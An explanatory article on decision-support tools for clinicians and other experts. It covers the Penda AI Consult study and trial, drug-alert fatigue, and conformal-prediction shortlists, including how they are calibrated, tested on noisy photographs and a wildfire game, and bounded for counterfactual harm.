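| Final colour | Diagnosis contained an error | Treatment contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

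The colours carried information, but the raters still found an error in a third of the treatments that ended in green, so a clinician could not rely on the tick to mean that a treatment was right. Errors in the choice of tests and scans occurred in about 30% of visits, regardless of the colour.

Penda's safety reports include some possible omission errors. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer alternative. The clinician might have made the same mistake without the tool, and a safety report can't show whether a clinician checked less carefully because the tool was there. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk.

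Some clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. This is encouraging given the evidence that other aids can erode skill, although part of what clinicians learned may have been how to write notes that avoid a red alert.

#### Did patients do better?

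Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial to measure patient outcomes, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

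Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, which is possible because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

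AI Consult may have made a difference to patients that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect treatment failure falling by half, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, as Michigan Public reports.

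A panel of six Kenyan family physicians again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians with the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. At least for red alerts, failing to follow good advice was apparently a bigger problem than following bad advice. The trial gave clinicians no incentive to follow the advice, which may help explain why patients benefited less than one would expect from the earlier study's error rates.

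### Why people click through warnings

The most familiar critiquing systems are the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. After a doctor enters an order, the program shows a warning if it finds a drug interaction, an allergy or an unusual dose. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In 2006, nearly 3,000 doctors in three American states overrode more than 90% of drug interaction alerts and 77% of allergy alerts, according to the trade publication McKnight's.

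Rates this high look like carelessness, but even a fairly accurate alert will usually be false if the hazard is rare. Let π be the share of orders that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, and f the share of safe orders that do. The chance that an alert is true is

P(dangerous | alert) = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose doctors at a hospital write 10,000 orders and 50 of them are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones, which produces 45 true alerts and 995 false ones. Only 4.3% of the alerts are true, so a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right about 96% of the time.

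She would also have little reason to stop. Each false alert takes time and gives her another experience of clicking through a warning without harm. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention alert fatigue. If it leads doctors to read only one alert in five, they will notice about 9 of the 45 true ones. The hospital might do better with a more selective alert that misses more of the hazards:

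| Per 10,000 orders (invented figures) | Sensitive alert | Selective alert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Safe orders flagged, out of 9,950 | 995 | 50 |
| Alerts that are true | 4.3% | 37.5% |
| Alerts that doctors read | 20% | 80% |
| Dangerous orders noticed | 9 | 24 |

The reading rates are guesses, and the result depends on them. If doctors read every alert, the sensitive version would be better, because they would notice 45 dangerous orders instead of 30. Penda's designers faced the same choice. In testing, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so they made that threshold more lenient and kept red for problems such as missing vital signs.

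The base rate also affects how much a doctor can infer from the absence of a warning. In the invented hospital, the sensitive alert does not fire on 8,960 orders, of which 5 are dangerous, so a doctor who sees no alert can reasonably feel reassured. At Penda, where treatment errors were common, the raters found an error in most treatments that ended in red, but a green tick was weak evidence that the treatment was right. Designers of drug alerts therefore have to worry more about false alarms, while designers of tools like AI Consult need to discourage clinicians from trusting the tick too much.

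A high override rate doesn't by itself show that alerts are failing. Van der Sijs and colleagues note that overrides may often be justified, and in the invented hospital the ideal override rate would be 96%. Doctors who override 90% of 235,000 alerts still heed 23,500 of them, and those could include most of the ones that matter. But some overrides are harder to defend. PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which more than 70% of overrides involved critical interactions and 53% of providers gave no clinical justification, though some of them may have had a good reason that they didn't record.

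Studies of prescribing are more favourable to alerts than the override rates suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies were of poor quality, and randomised trials, the better design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found moderate evidence that decision support reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. It also found alert fatigue and overdependence on alerts. The net effect is hard to estimate because studies usually measured either the benefits or the harms, not both.

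Hospitals can't easily solve the problem by switching off the alerts that doctors override most. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that doing this hospital-wide was problematic, because physicians differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in how they monitor patients. A warning familiar to a heart specialist may be new to a surgeon. They suggest studying alerts that depend on the clinician's knowledge or specialty, and less intrusive alerts for patients whose test results stay within limits. Blocking every order that triggers an alert would stop doctors from clicking through, but with the sensitive alert it would also hold up 995 safe prescriptions to stop 45 dangerous ones.

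## Restricting an expert to a computed shortlist

A shortlist computed for each case can be more selective than a rule that blocks every order with an alert, because it removes only the answers that look unlikely for that patient. Its designer can also set in advance how often it may remove the correct answer.

In one system developed at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) scores every possible answer. The system removes the answers with poor scores, and the expert has to choose from the rest. The group proposed this design in an earlier paper, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested it on people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*.

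The design is based on the claim that experts can use it without knowing when to trust the program. With ordinary advice, a doctor has to judge in every case whether the program is right, which people often do badly. A lenient shortlist leaves her with much the same problem, since she has to decide when to choose an answer that isn't on it. With a strict one, she only has to pick the best answer on the list. The designer has already decided how far to trust the program by choosing how often the list may leave out the right answer.

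Restricting an expert to a shortlist can improve accuracy on average, but the expert will be wrong whenever the list omits the right answer. The design helps only if narrowing the choices prevents more mistakes than these omissions cause.

### Building a prediction set

The shortlist is a prediction set, and the group builds it with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants shortlists of diagnoses for patients with sudden breathlessness, and accepts that a list may omit the true diagnosis in 20% of cases. (That would be a dangerous allowance in a real emergency department, but it keeps the numbers small. All the figures are invented.)

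1. The hospital collects nine past patients whose true diagnosis it knows and whom the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each of them, it computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier thought the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the nine scores: 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.72, 0.93.
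4. With m calibration cases and an error allowance α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.72.
5. When a new patient arrives, the system scores each candidate diagnosis in the same way and keeps those at or below 0.72.

| Candidate diagnosis | Classifier's probability | Score | On the shortlist? |
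|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 52% | 0.48 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 12% | 0.88 | No |
| Blood clot in the lung | 5% | 0.95 | No |

The doctor must therefore choose between pneumonia and heart failure.

Using the eighth score as the cutoff puts the true diagnosis on the list 80% of the time, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine. In that case, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores, ignoring ties. In eight of those ten positions, it is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score, so the true diagnosis makes the list. A poor classifier gets the same coverage, but its lists are longer.

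Changing the allowance changes the list in a regular way:

| Error allowance | Threshold | Shortlist for the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | Pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |
| 20% | 0.72 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| 30% | 0.55 | Pneumonia |
| 40% | 0.41 | Empty |

Each list contains the one below it. An empty list can't contain the true diagnosis, so the system can let the doctor choose from all four. If a list has only one diagnosis, she has no choice to make. An allowance of 5% isn't possible here, because it would require the tenth smallest of nine scores.

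The guaranteed coverage is an average over the sets of calibration cases a hospital might have collected. A hospital's actual coverage varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points if it has nine calibration cases and under 4 points if it has 120. This variation matters more if the designer tries many thresholds and keeps the one that works best. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore use a stricter guarantee, which keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance of the target for nearly all sufficiently large calibration sets.

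Coverage also averages over patients. Suppose 2% of breathless patients have a blood clot in the lung, and the system leaves that diagnosis off the list for every one of them. If it includes the true diagnosis for 97% of the others, overall coverage is still 95%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies this problem in two large image collections, using a simulated expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, so the expert's accuracy on each category equals that category's coverage. A modified scoring method raised the lowest of these accuracies and only slightly reduced the highest.

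### When a shortlist improves accuracy

Under a strict system, the expert can be right only if the list contains the true answer. Apart from empty lists, it follows that

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the list contains the true answer

Take an expert who is right 76% of the time alone. At 95% coverage, she has to be right in more than 0.76 / 0.95 = 80% of the covered cases to gain anything. If the classifier alone is right 84.8% of the time, the pair must do better still to achieve complementarity:

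| Coverage | Accuracy on covered cases needed to beat the expert alone | Needed to beat the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 95.0% | Impossible |

An expert who is right 76% of the time on her own may need to improve by less than four points to reach 80% on the covered cases. If she finds the uncovered cases harder, her accuracy on the covered ones is already above 76%, and she loses little when the shortlist omits the answers to the rest. Let b be her accuracy alone on the uncovered cases. At 95% coverage, the shortlist has to raise her accuracy on the covered cases by more than 0.05b / 0.95, which is 4 points if b is 76% but only about 2 if b is 40%. A shortlist therefore does the least damage when the expert also finds the uncovered cases hard. If she finds them easy, it excludes answers she would have got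 right.

The best allowance also depends on how people choose from a list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* simulates a second person, who picks from the list at random. With lists of two and 80% coverage, the random guesser is right 40% of the time and the perfect expert 80%. With all four diagnoses on every list, the guesser falls to 25% and the expert rises to 100%. Real doctors are somewhere in between, so a designer can't pick the allowance from the classifier alone.

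### The study with 2,751 people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 1,200 photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of thing, such as a bear, a bicycle or an oven. Visual noise made the photographs hard to recognise. They set aside 120 photographs for calibration and recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The researchers call these participants experts, but the task needed no special training.

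Participants made 194,407 choices and together saw every photograph with every shortlist that any threshold could produce for it. The researchers could therefore calculate afterwards how accurate people would be under any allowance. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

The researchers compared a strict version with a lenient one, which added an option called "Other" for labels outside the list. The lenient version seems safer, since a person who notices that the right answer is missing can still give it. But people were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive allowance. (At very large allowances the two versions converge, because many lists are empty and people choose from all 16 labels in both.)

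To explain this, the researchers counted how often participants in the lenient version chose the true label when the list lacked it, and how often they chose a wrong label when the list contained the true one. The first was consistently less common.

This count doesn't quite isolate the harm done by the "Other" option, because some of the failures must have come from picking the wrong label on the list, which the strict version also allows. The accuracy figures are better evidence. A strict system gets every case wrong when a non-empty list lacks the answer, so it can only have higher overall accuracy if people do better with it when the list contains the answer. The freedom to leave the list must therefore have lost participants more correct answers when the list contained the answer than it gained them when it didn't.

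This is partly because, at 90% coverage, nine lists in ten contain the right answer, so a person who feels unsure about a list usually has one that contains it. Going outside the list improves her accuracy only if she is more likely to find the right answer there than she was to pick it from the list.

The result may not carry over to people who know things the classifier doesn't. These participants saw the same noisy photograph as the classifier and had no other evidence that a label was missing. A doctor whose patient has just described a long flight and a swollen calf has a much better reason to suspect a blood clot that isn't on the shortlist. If doctors leave the shortlist for good reasons like this, a lenient system could do better than a strict one, but the study can't show how much extra information that would take.

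### Does a shorter list always help?

The case for restriction assumes that removing wrong answers makes the right one easier to find. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez state this assumption in two forms. Let C be a shortlist that contains the true answer, and C′ a longer shortlist that includes everything in C.

- Interventional monotonicity: for any given case, people are on average at least as likely to be right with C as with C′.
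- Counterfactual monotonicity: any person who would be right with C′ on a particular occasion would also be right with C on that same occasion.

The individual version implies the average one, but not the other way round. A shorter list could help ten people and confuse two, which would satisfy the average version and violate the individual one.

An experiment can test whether the assumption holds on average by showing different lists to different people. The researchers had too few answers to test this for each photograph, so they grouped photographs by difficulty and participants by ability. Within these groups, participants did better with shorter lists as long as the photographs weren't too easy. This supports the assumption for typical photographs, though it could still fail for some individual ones.

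No experiment can directly test the individual version, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. It isn't obviously true in medicine. A doctor who sees "blood clot in the lung" on a list might order a scan that rules out a clot and happens to show pneumonia. If the clot weren't on the list, she might skip the scan and wrongly settle on heart failure.

The individual assumption is useful because it makes the best allowance much faster to find. With 120 calibration photographs there are 120 possible thresholds, and the obvious approach is to try each one many times. The researchers' method instead starts with the middle threshold and draws conclusions about others from each answer:

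- If the participant is right, she would also have been right with any shorter list that still contained the answer, and wrong with any list that didn't.
- If she is wrong although the list contains the answer, she would also have been wrong with any longer list.
- If the list doesn't contain the answer, every shorter non-empty list would have failed too.

Each answer settles the result for at least about half of the remaining thresholds. The method then tries the middle one of those still open, so it needs about 7 answers to learn something about all 120 thresholds, while standard methods need 120. Such searches are usually judged by their regret, which is the accuracy lost by trying inferior thresholds. After t of T planned decisions with m thresholds, the bound on expected regret is of order √(t · m · log T) for standard methods and √(t · log m · log T) for the new one.

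In the study, the versions of the search that used the assumption had lower regret than those that didn't, which is indirect evidence that the assumption holds. The researchers also shuffled right and wrong answers between lists of different lengths to break the assumption. When they did this for every photograph, one version of the search still found a threshold with an accuracy only 3.8% below the best available, so the search can work reasonably well even if the assumption is false.

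The search requires someone to find out the true answer after each decision. This is easy with labelled photographs, but in a hospital it may take weeks, and some patients never get a definite diagnosis. A designer could run the search on past cases with known answers before the system goes live, but those cases may differ from the ones doctors see later.

### Lists fitted to an expert's confusions

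A conformal shortlist always consists of the answers that the classifier ranks highest, regardless of which answers the expert tends to mix up. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that other shortlists can therefore work better.

In one example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% of being correct. The expert never confuses the second with the third, but she often confuses each of them with the first. With the best conformal list, which contains all three, she is right 49% of the time. With a list of only the second and third, she is right whenever one of them is correct, which is 35% + 25% = 60% of the time.

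That list omits the most likely answer. If these were diagnoses, the system would leave out the most common disease because the doctor is bad at recognising it, and the 40% of patients who have it would all be misdiagnosed. Average accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of what a hospital wants. Few doctors would accept such a list, and a designer would need to add a rule against it.

De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of answers grows. In general, even getting reasonably close is hard. With 16 labels the problem is small, since a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists. For larger problems, the paper offers a greedy method that builds a list one answer at a time, each time adding whichever answer does most for the expert's estimated accuracy. It estimates the accuracy with a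 list S as

Σ f(y) × c(y, y) / Σ c(y′, y)

The first sum runs over the answers y in S and the second over the answers y′ in S. Here f(y) is the classifier's probability for y, and c(y′, y) is how often the expert working alone chooses y′ when the correct answer is y.

The researchers tested this method on the same kind of noisy photographs, with a simulated expert whose confusions matched those of real people:

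| Noise level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal lists | Greedy lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having a shortlist, and fitting it to the expert adds at most 1.4 points. But the simulated expert chose from lists exactly as the formula assumes, so real people could gain less from either method.

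Other research on prediction sets offers little direct evidence about people. De Toni and colleagues cite a handful of studies as evidence that conformal sets may help experts. One of these, by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller in 2022, used lenient lists. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), it also left some cases entirely to the expert, which shortened the lists for the rest. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the shortlist to choose which of several experts' answers to count in each case. This method did better than simpler ways of choosing, but Paat and Shen tested it in a simulation on labels from existing datasets.

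### Limiting a sequence of actions

Many high-stakes jobs involve a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. These choices have no single right answer to put on a list, so conformal coverage doesn't apply directly. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) adapted the design to this setting and tested it with a wildfire-fighting game.

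The game takes place on a map of 100 squares. Some are burning, and at each step the player puts out the fire in one of them. Fire then spreads at random to neighbouring squares, more easily to those with more trees. A burning square left alone burns out after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy squares left when the last fire goes out.

The researchers trained an AI on 150,000 simulated games to estimate how good it would be to put out each burning square. The system rescales these estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst 0, and then lets the player choose any action whose score is close enough to the best:

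C(x) = the best action, plus every action a with q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here q(a) is the rescaled score, ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much freedom the player has, and W is a small random boost. Ignoring the boost, suppose four squares are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. If ε is 0.4, the player can also choose the third. At ε = 1 the player has a free choice, and at ε = 0 the player almost always has to do what the AI would do.

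The boost makes the search for the best ε easier. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add an action in many situations, and the results could jump. With it, the chance of each list changes gradually. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average result v then satisfies

|v(ε) − v(ε′)| ≤ L × |ε − ε′|

for some constant L, so similar settings give similar results. The search uses this to skip most settings. It divides the range of ε in half and tries the midpoint of each half over several games. It discards any part whose midpoint does so badly that the best setting is unlikely to be there, halves the remaining parts, and repeats with more games for each. When the researchers ran this search on the recorded games, it found a good setting with fewer games than a method that spread its trials evenly.

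#### What the players gained

In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games, with different amounts of freedom. The researchers paid players by the hour and doubled the pay of the top 10%. Players did best with ε at around 0.1, a fairly tight limit. At that setting, they did 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

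These percentages refer to squares lost, because the game's reward is minus the number of squares that catch fire. If people playing freely lost 50 squares, people with the system would lose about 35.2 and the AI alone would lose about 36.0. Most of the benefit over unaided play therefore came from the AI, which could have cut losses by 28% without a human player. In this example, the players' choices would save less than one additional square per game.

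Still, the restricted players' gain over the AI is notable because the AI was much better at the game than they were on their own. In earlier studies of advice, people paired with a better machine tended to do worse than the machine alone. The restricted players could correct some of the AI's choices but could not make a really bad choice themselves.

The size of the gain over the AI is less certain than the p-value suggests. The researchers tried about 40 values of ε and reported the gain at the best one, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. However, there was also a gain over the AI at several neighbouring values of ε, which supports the finding.

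Straitouri and colleagues say that by design, people using the system do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI alone. At one end of the range of ε the person chooses freely, and at the other the AI in effect makes the choice, so the best setting can't be worse than either end. But this applies to the true best setting, which a hospital would have to estimate from limited data. The setting it picks could do worse than either the person or the AI alone.

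### From photographs and games to hospitals

The participants in both experiments were members of the public who labelled photographs or played a fire-fighting game, so neither experiment shows that a strict shortlist would help doctors treat patients. The researchers call for studies in real settings but point to the expense, as the photograph study cost £7,150 even without specialists.

Doctors can examine the patient and ask questions, so they may choose better from a shortlist than people who see only a blurred photograph. But what they learn also makes it more harmful to stop them from choosing outside the list. Each photograph also had exactly one correct label out of 16, whereas a patient can have pneumonia and heart failure together, or a disease that the designer never included among the labels.

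Both experiments also scored all errors of the same kind equally, so labelling a bear as a dog counted the same as labelling an oven as a clock. In medicine, however, missing a blood clot in the lung can kill a patient, while treating a mild viral infection as bacterial usually does much less harm. A hospital could set a more generous threshold for dangerous diagnoses so that the system rarely removes them, but its lists would then be longer and the benefit of restriction smaller.

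The coverage guarantee may fail in a new hospital because it requires new patients to resemble the calibration cases. The hospital can recalibrate with its own patients, but it won't know to do so until it notices that coverage has dropped.

The system can learn that a tight limit is harmful only by imposing it on someone while it searches for the best setting. In the wildfire game, this destroys only imaginary trees, but in a hospital it could harm patients. A hospital would have to restrict the search to settings it already has good reason to think are safe, or run it on existing records, which can't show what doctors would have chosen from a different list.

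### Sets for each action

Unlike a diagnosis, the result of a treatment depends on what the doctor chooses, so Zheng and Jin compute a separate prediction set C(x, a) for each action a. Each set contains likely outcomes, whereas the shortlists above contain options.

Their rule compares the worst outcome in each set. If u(a, y) is the value of action a followed by outcome y, it chooses the action with the largest value of

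min u(a, y) over the outcomes y in C(x, a)

They tested this on data from a marketing experiment, in which a company had sent promotional emails to a random two-thirds of 64,000 customers. The outcome was whether a customer visited the company's website, and the researchers assigned these values:

| | Customer does not visit | Customer visits |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

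Suppose a customer is likely to visit only after receiving an email. A single set of likely outcomes for both actions has to include both "visit" and "no visit". The worst case is then worth 0.25 without an email and 0.10 with one, so the rule sends no email. With a separate set for each action, the likely outcome is "no visit" without an email, worth 0.40, and "visit" with one, worth 0.90, so the rule sends the email.

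Separate sets need a different kind of coverage guarantee. Suppose there are two actions, and the set for each is wrong in 10% of cases. A wrong set may leave out a bad outcome, which makes its action look better than it is and more likely to be chosen. If the two sets fail in different cases and the rule picks the misleading one every time, the set for the chosen action will be wrong in 20% of cases. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the action that the rule actually selects, which they call policy-coupled coverage:

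P(the outcome of the chosen action is in that action's set) ≥ 1 − α

This is circular, because the sets determine the action and the action determines which set has to be right. To avoid this, the method uses one part of the data to learn which action the rule will pick for each kind of case, and then fixes that choice. It sets the thresholds with another part, using only past cases in which the action taken matches the rule's. Cases in which that action was less common get more weight, to correct for how actions were chosen in the past.

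On the marketing data, coverage stayed close to the target for error allowances from 2% to 20%. The average guaranteed value, meaning the value of the worst outcome in the chosen action's set, was consistently higher than with a single set. This comparison covered only guarantees, so it doesn't show that actual outcomes were better. The method also requires knowing or estimating how likely each past action was to be chosen. A randomised experiment provides these probabilities, but medical records often don't, because doctors choose treatments for reasons they never write down.

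The rule selects an action itself, and no person took part in the tests. A designer could turn it into a constraint by removing every treatment whose worst likely outcome falls below some minimum and letting the doctor choose among the rest. Policy-coupled coverage would then not be enough, because she might pick a treatment that the rule wouldn't have. Zheng and Jin also define a stronger, universal version that holds for any way of choosing based on the recorded facts about a case. Even that wouldn't fully cover a doctor whose choice is partly based on what the patient has just told her, and such information is one of the main reasons to leave her a choice.

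## Harm when the shortlist omits the right answer

The strict shortlists in the photograph study raised average accuracy, but some people whose list omitted the right label would have chosen it if they had worked alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a way to limit how often a shortlist causes such counterfactual harm. They measure the harm in a single case as

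h = max(0, r_alone − r_list)

Here r_alone is 1 if the expert is right without the system and 0 if she is wrong, and r_list is defined the same way for her answer with the shortlist. The harm rate H is the average of h over all cases.

An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts from a decision made with the system and compares it with what the expert would have done alone. A hospital using that definition would have to deploy the system, and perhaps harm patients, before it could estimate the harm. Straitouri and colleagues instead start from decisions that experts have already made alone.

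### Why average accuracy hides harm

Suppose an expert working alone is right in 77 of 100 cases. A strict shortlist omits the right answer in 3 of those 77 and helps her get 10 of the other 23 right. If she still gets the other 74 of the 77 right, her accuracy rises to 77 − 3 + 10 = 84%, and the harm rate is 3%.

Accuracy shows only the difference between the cases she gains and the cases she loses, so very different systems can look the same:

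| Right alone, wrong with the list | Wrong alone, right with the list | Accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 84% |
| 14 | 21 | 84% |

In the second row, the list also confuses her in 11 cases where it contains the right answer. Comparing experts who have the list with experts who don't gives only each group's average accuracy, so it can't show which row is true.

The figure of 3% depends on the stronger of the two monotonicity assumptions, that a shorter list containing the right answer never makes a person go wrong. Harm then comes only from omissions:

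H = P(right alone, and the list omits the right answer)

A hospital can count these cases in its records of unaided decisions, but Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on this untestable assumption when the stakes are high.

The weaker, testable assumption is that people do at least as well on average with the shorter list. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 21 of the 23 cases that the expert gets wrong alone. It then contains the right answer in 74 + 21 = 95 cases, and she gets 21 of those wrong alone. With the list she should make no more than 21 errors in the 95 cases, but they may be different errors. At worst, all of them fall in cases she would have got right alone. The harm rate therefore lies between two bounds:

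P(right alone, omitted) ≤ H ≤ P(right alone, omitted) + P(wrong alone, included)

In the example, this puts H between 3% and 3% + 21% = 24%.

The upper bound is very conservative. If the expert lost 24 cases and gained all 21, her accuracy would be 74%. A trial that measured 84% would rule this out and lower the maximum harm to 14%. The formula also gives an upper bound of 23% for a shortlist of every possible answer, which can't cause harm because it doesn't restrict the expert's choice. Straitouri and colleagues often found a large gap between the bounds in their data and suggest looking for other assumptions that would narrow it.

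### Setting a limit from past cases

To enforce a limit, a designer needs past cases with known answers and a record of what experts decided alone. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the cases in which the expert was right and the shortlist would have omitted the right answer. If there are k such cases among n, the threshold meets a harm limit of α when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a harmful one. With 199 invented past cases, the results might be:

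| Shortlists | Harmful omissions | (k + 1) / (n + 1) | Meets a 3% limit? | Meets a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 5 | 3.0% | Yes | No |
| Short | 12 | 6.5% | No | No |

Under the stronger assumption, this keeps expected harm within the limit, averaged over the sets of past cases the hospital might have collected. With fewer than 99 past cases, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, so the system has to show every option.

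Under the weaker assumption, the designer divides the limit between the two parts of the upper bound. Longer lists reduce the first part but increase the second, because they contain the right answer in more of the cases that experts got wrong on their own. A threshold can therefore fail because it makes the lists too long or too short, and sometimes no threshold will pass. In the 100-case example, the second part alone is 21%, so the designer couldn't certify a limit of 5%.

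Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs with five classifiers, using answers from 145 people who had worked alone and data from the 2,751 people who had chosen from shortlists. Under the stronger assumption, they estimated that every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the noisier photographs there was a trade-off between accuracy and harm, and a 1% limit on harm excluded the most accurate systems. That limit may have lowered accuracy only slightly, since accuracy was highest at settings where harm was close to 1%. On easier photographs the trade-off was minimal.

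### Whether a net gain justifies the harm

A hospital could reject the 1% limit and use the most accurate shortlist. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Some patients would have had the right diagnosis if their doctor had worked alone.
2. The system made that diagnosis impossible.
3. Causing an error is worse than failing to prevent one.

If all three are true, correct diagnoses for other patients don't fully make up for the errors that the system forces.

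The first premise is very likely true of a large group of patients, but normally nobody can tell which patients they are. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to basing decisions on counterfactual harm partly because no one can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Even a perfect randomised trial only bounds the number of patients a treatment harms. A hospital could see some of the harm directly if doctors recorded a diagnosis before seeing the shortlist, although doing so might change how they think about the case.

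The second premise holds for any strict system in which no one can approve an excluded diagnosis.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Its supporters can appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". They can also point out that the designer chose a rule knowing that it would overrule some correct doctors, which seems different from a doctor's honest mistake. Opponents can reply that a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whoever caused it. In the 100-case example, a hospital that rejects the shortlist also chooses knowingly, protecting 3 patients but leaving 10 others with errors it could have prevented.

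One compromise is to count each harm as w times as bad as a missed benefit. The hospital then accepts the shortlist if

cases gained − w × cases lost ≥ 0

With 10 gained and 3 lost, the hospital accepts the system for any weight w up to about 3.3. With 21 gained and 14 lost, it accepts only up to 1.5. At w = 2 it would accept one system and reject the other, although both are right 84% of the time. Accuracy is therefore enough to judge a shortlist if all errors count equally, but anyone who gives forced errors more weight also needs to know the harm rate, which is hard to measure.

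Sawant and Stensrud would compare options by their expected utility, meaning the average value of their outcomes. They use an invented example about tuberculosis to show that minimising counterfactual harm can lead to inconsistent choices:

| Treatment | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 6 keep a dormant infection | 1 in 6 die |
| Strong antibiotics | 1 in 2 recover, with side effects | 1 in 2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
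| Weak antibiotics | 1 in 6 recover, without side effects | 5 in 6 develop tuberculosis resistant to fewer drugs |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. This rule fails because it is based on how many patients do better, not on how much better they do.

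This is less of a problem for the photograph shortlists, where an answer is either right or wrong. Sawant and Stensrud accept that in such cases, if benefits and harms have equal weight, the two approaches recommend the same choice. A harm limit also compares every shortlist with the same baseline, the unaided expert, so the comparisons can't form a cycle. The problem could return if a hospital accounted for differences in disease severity and compared each new system with the previous one.

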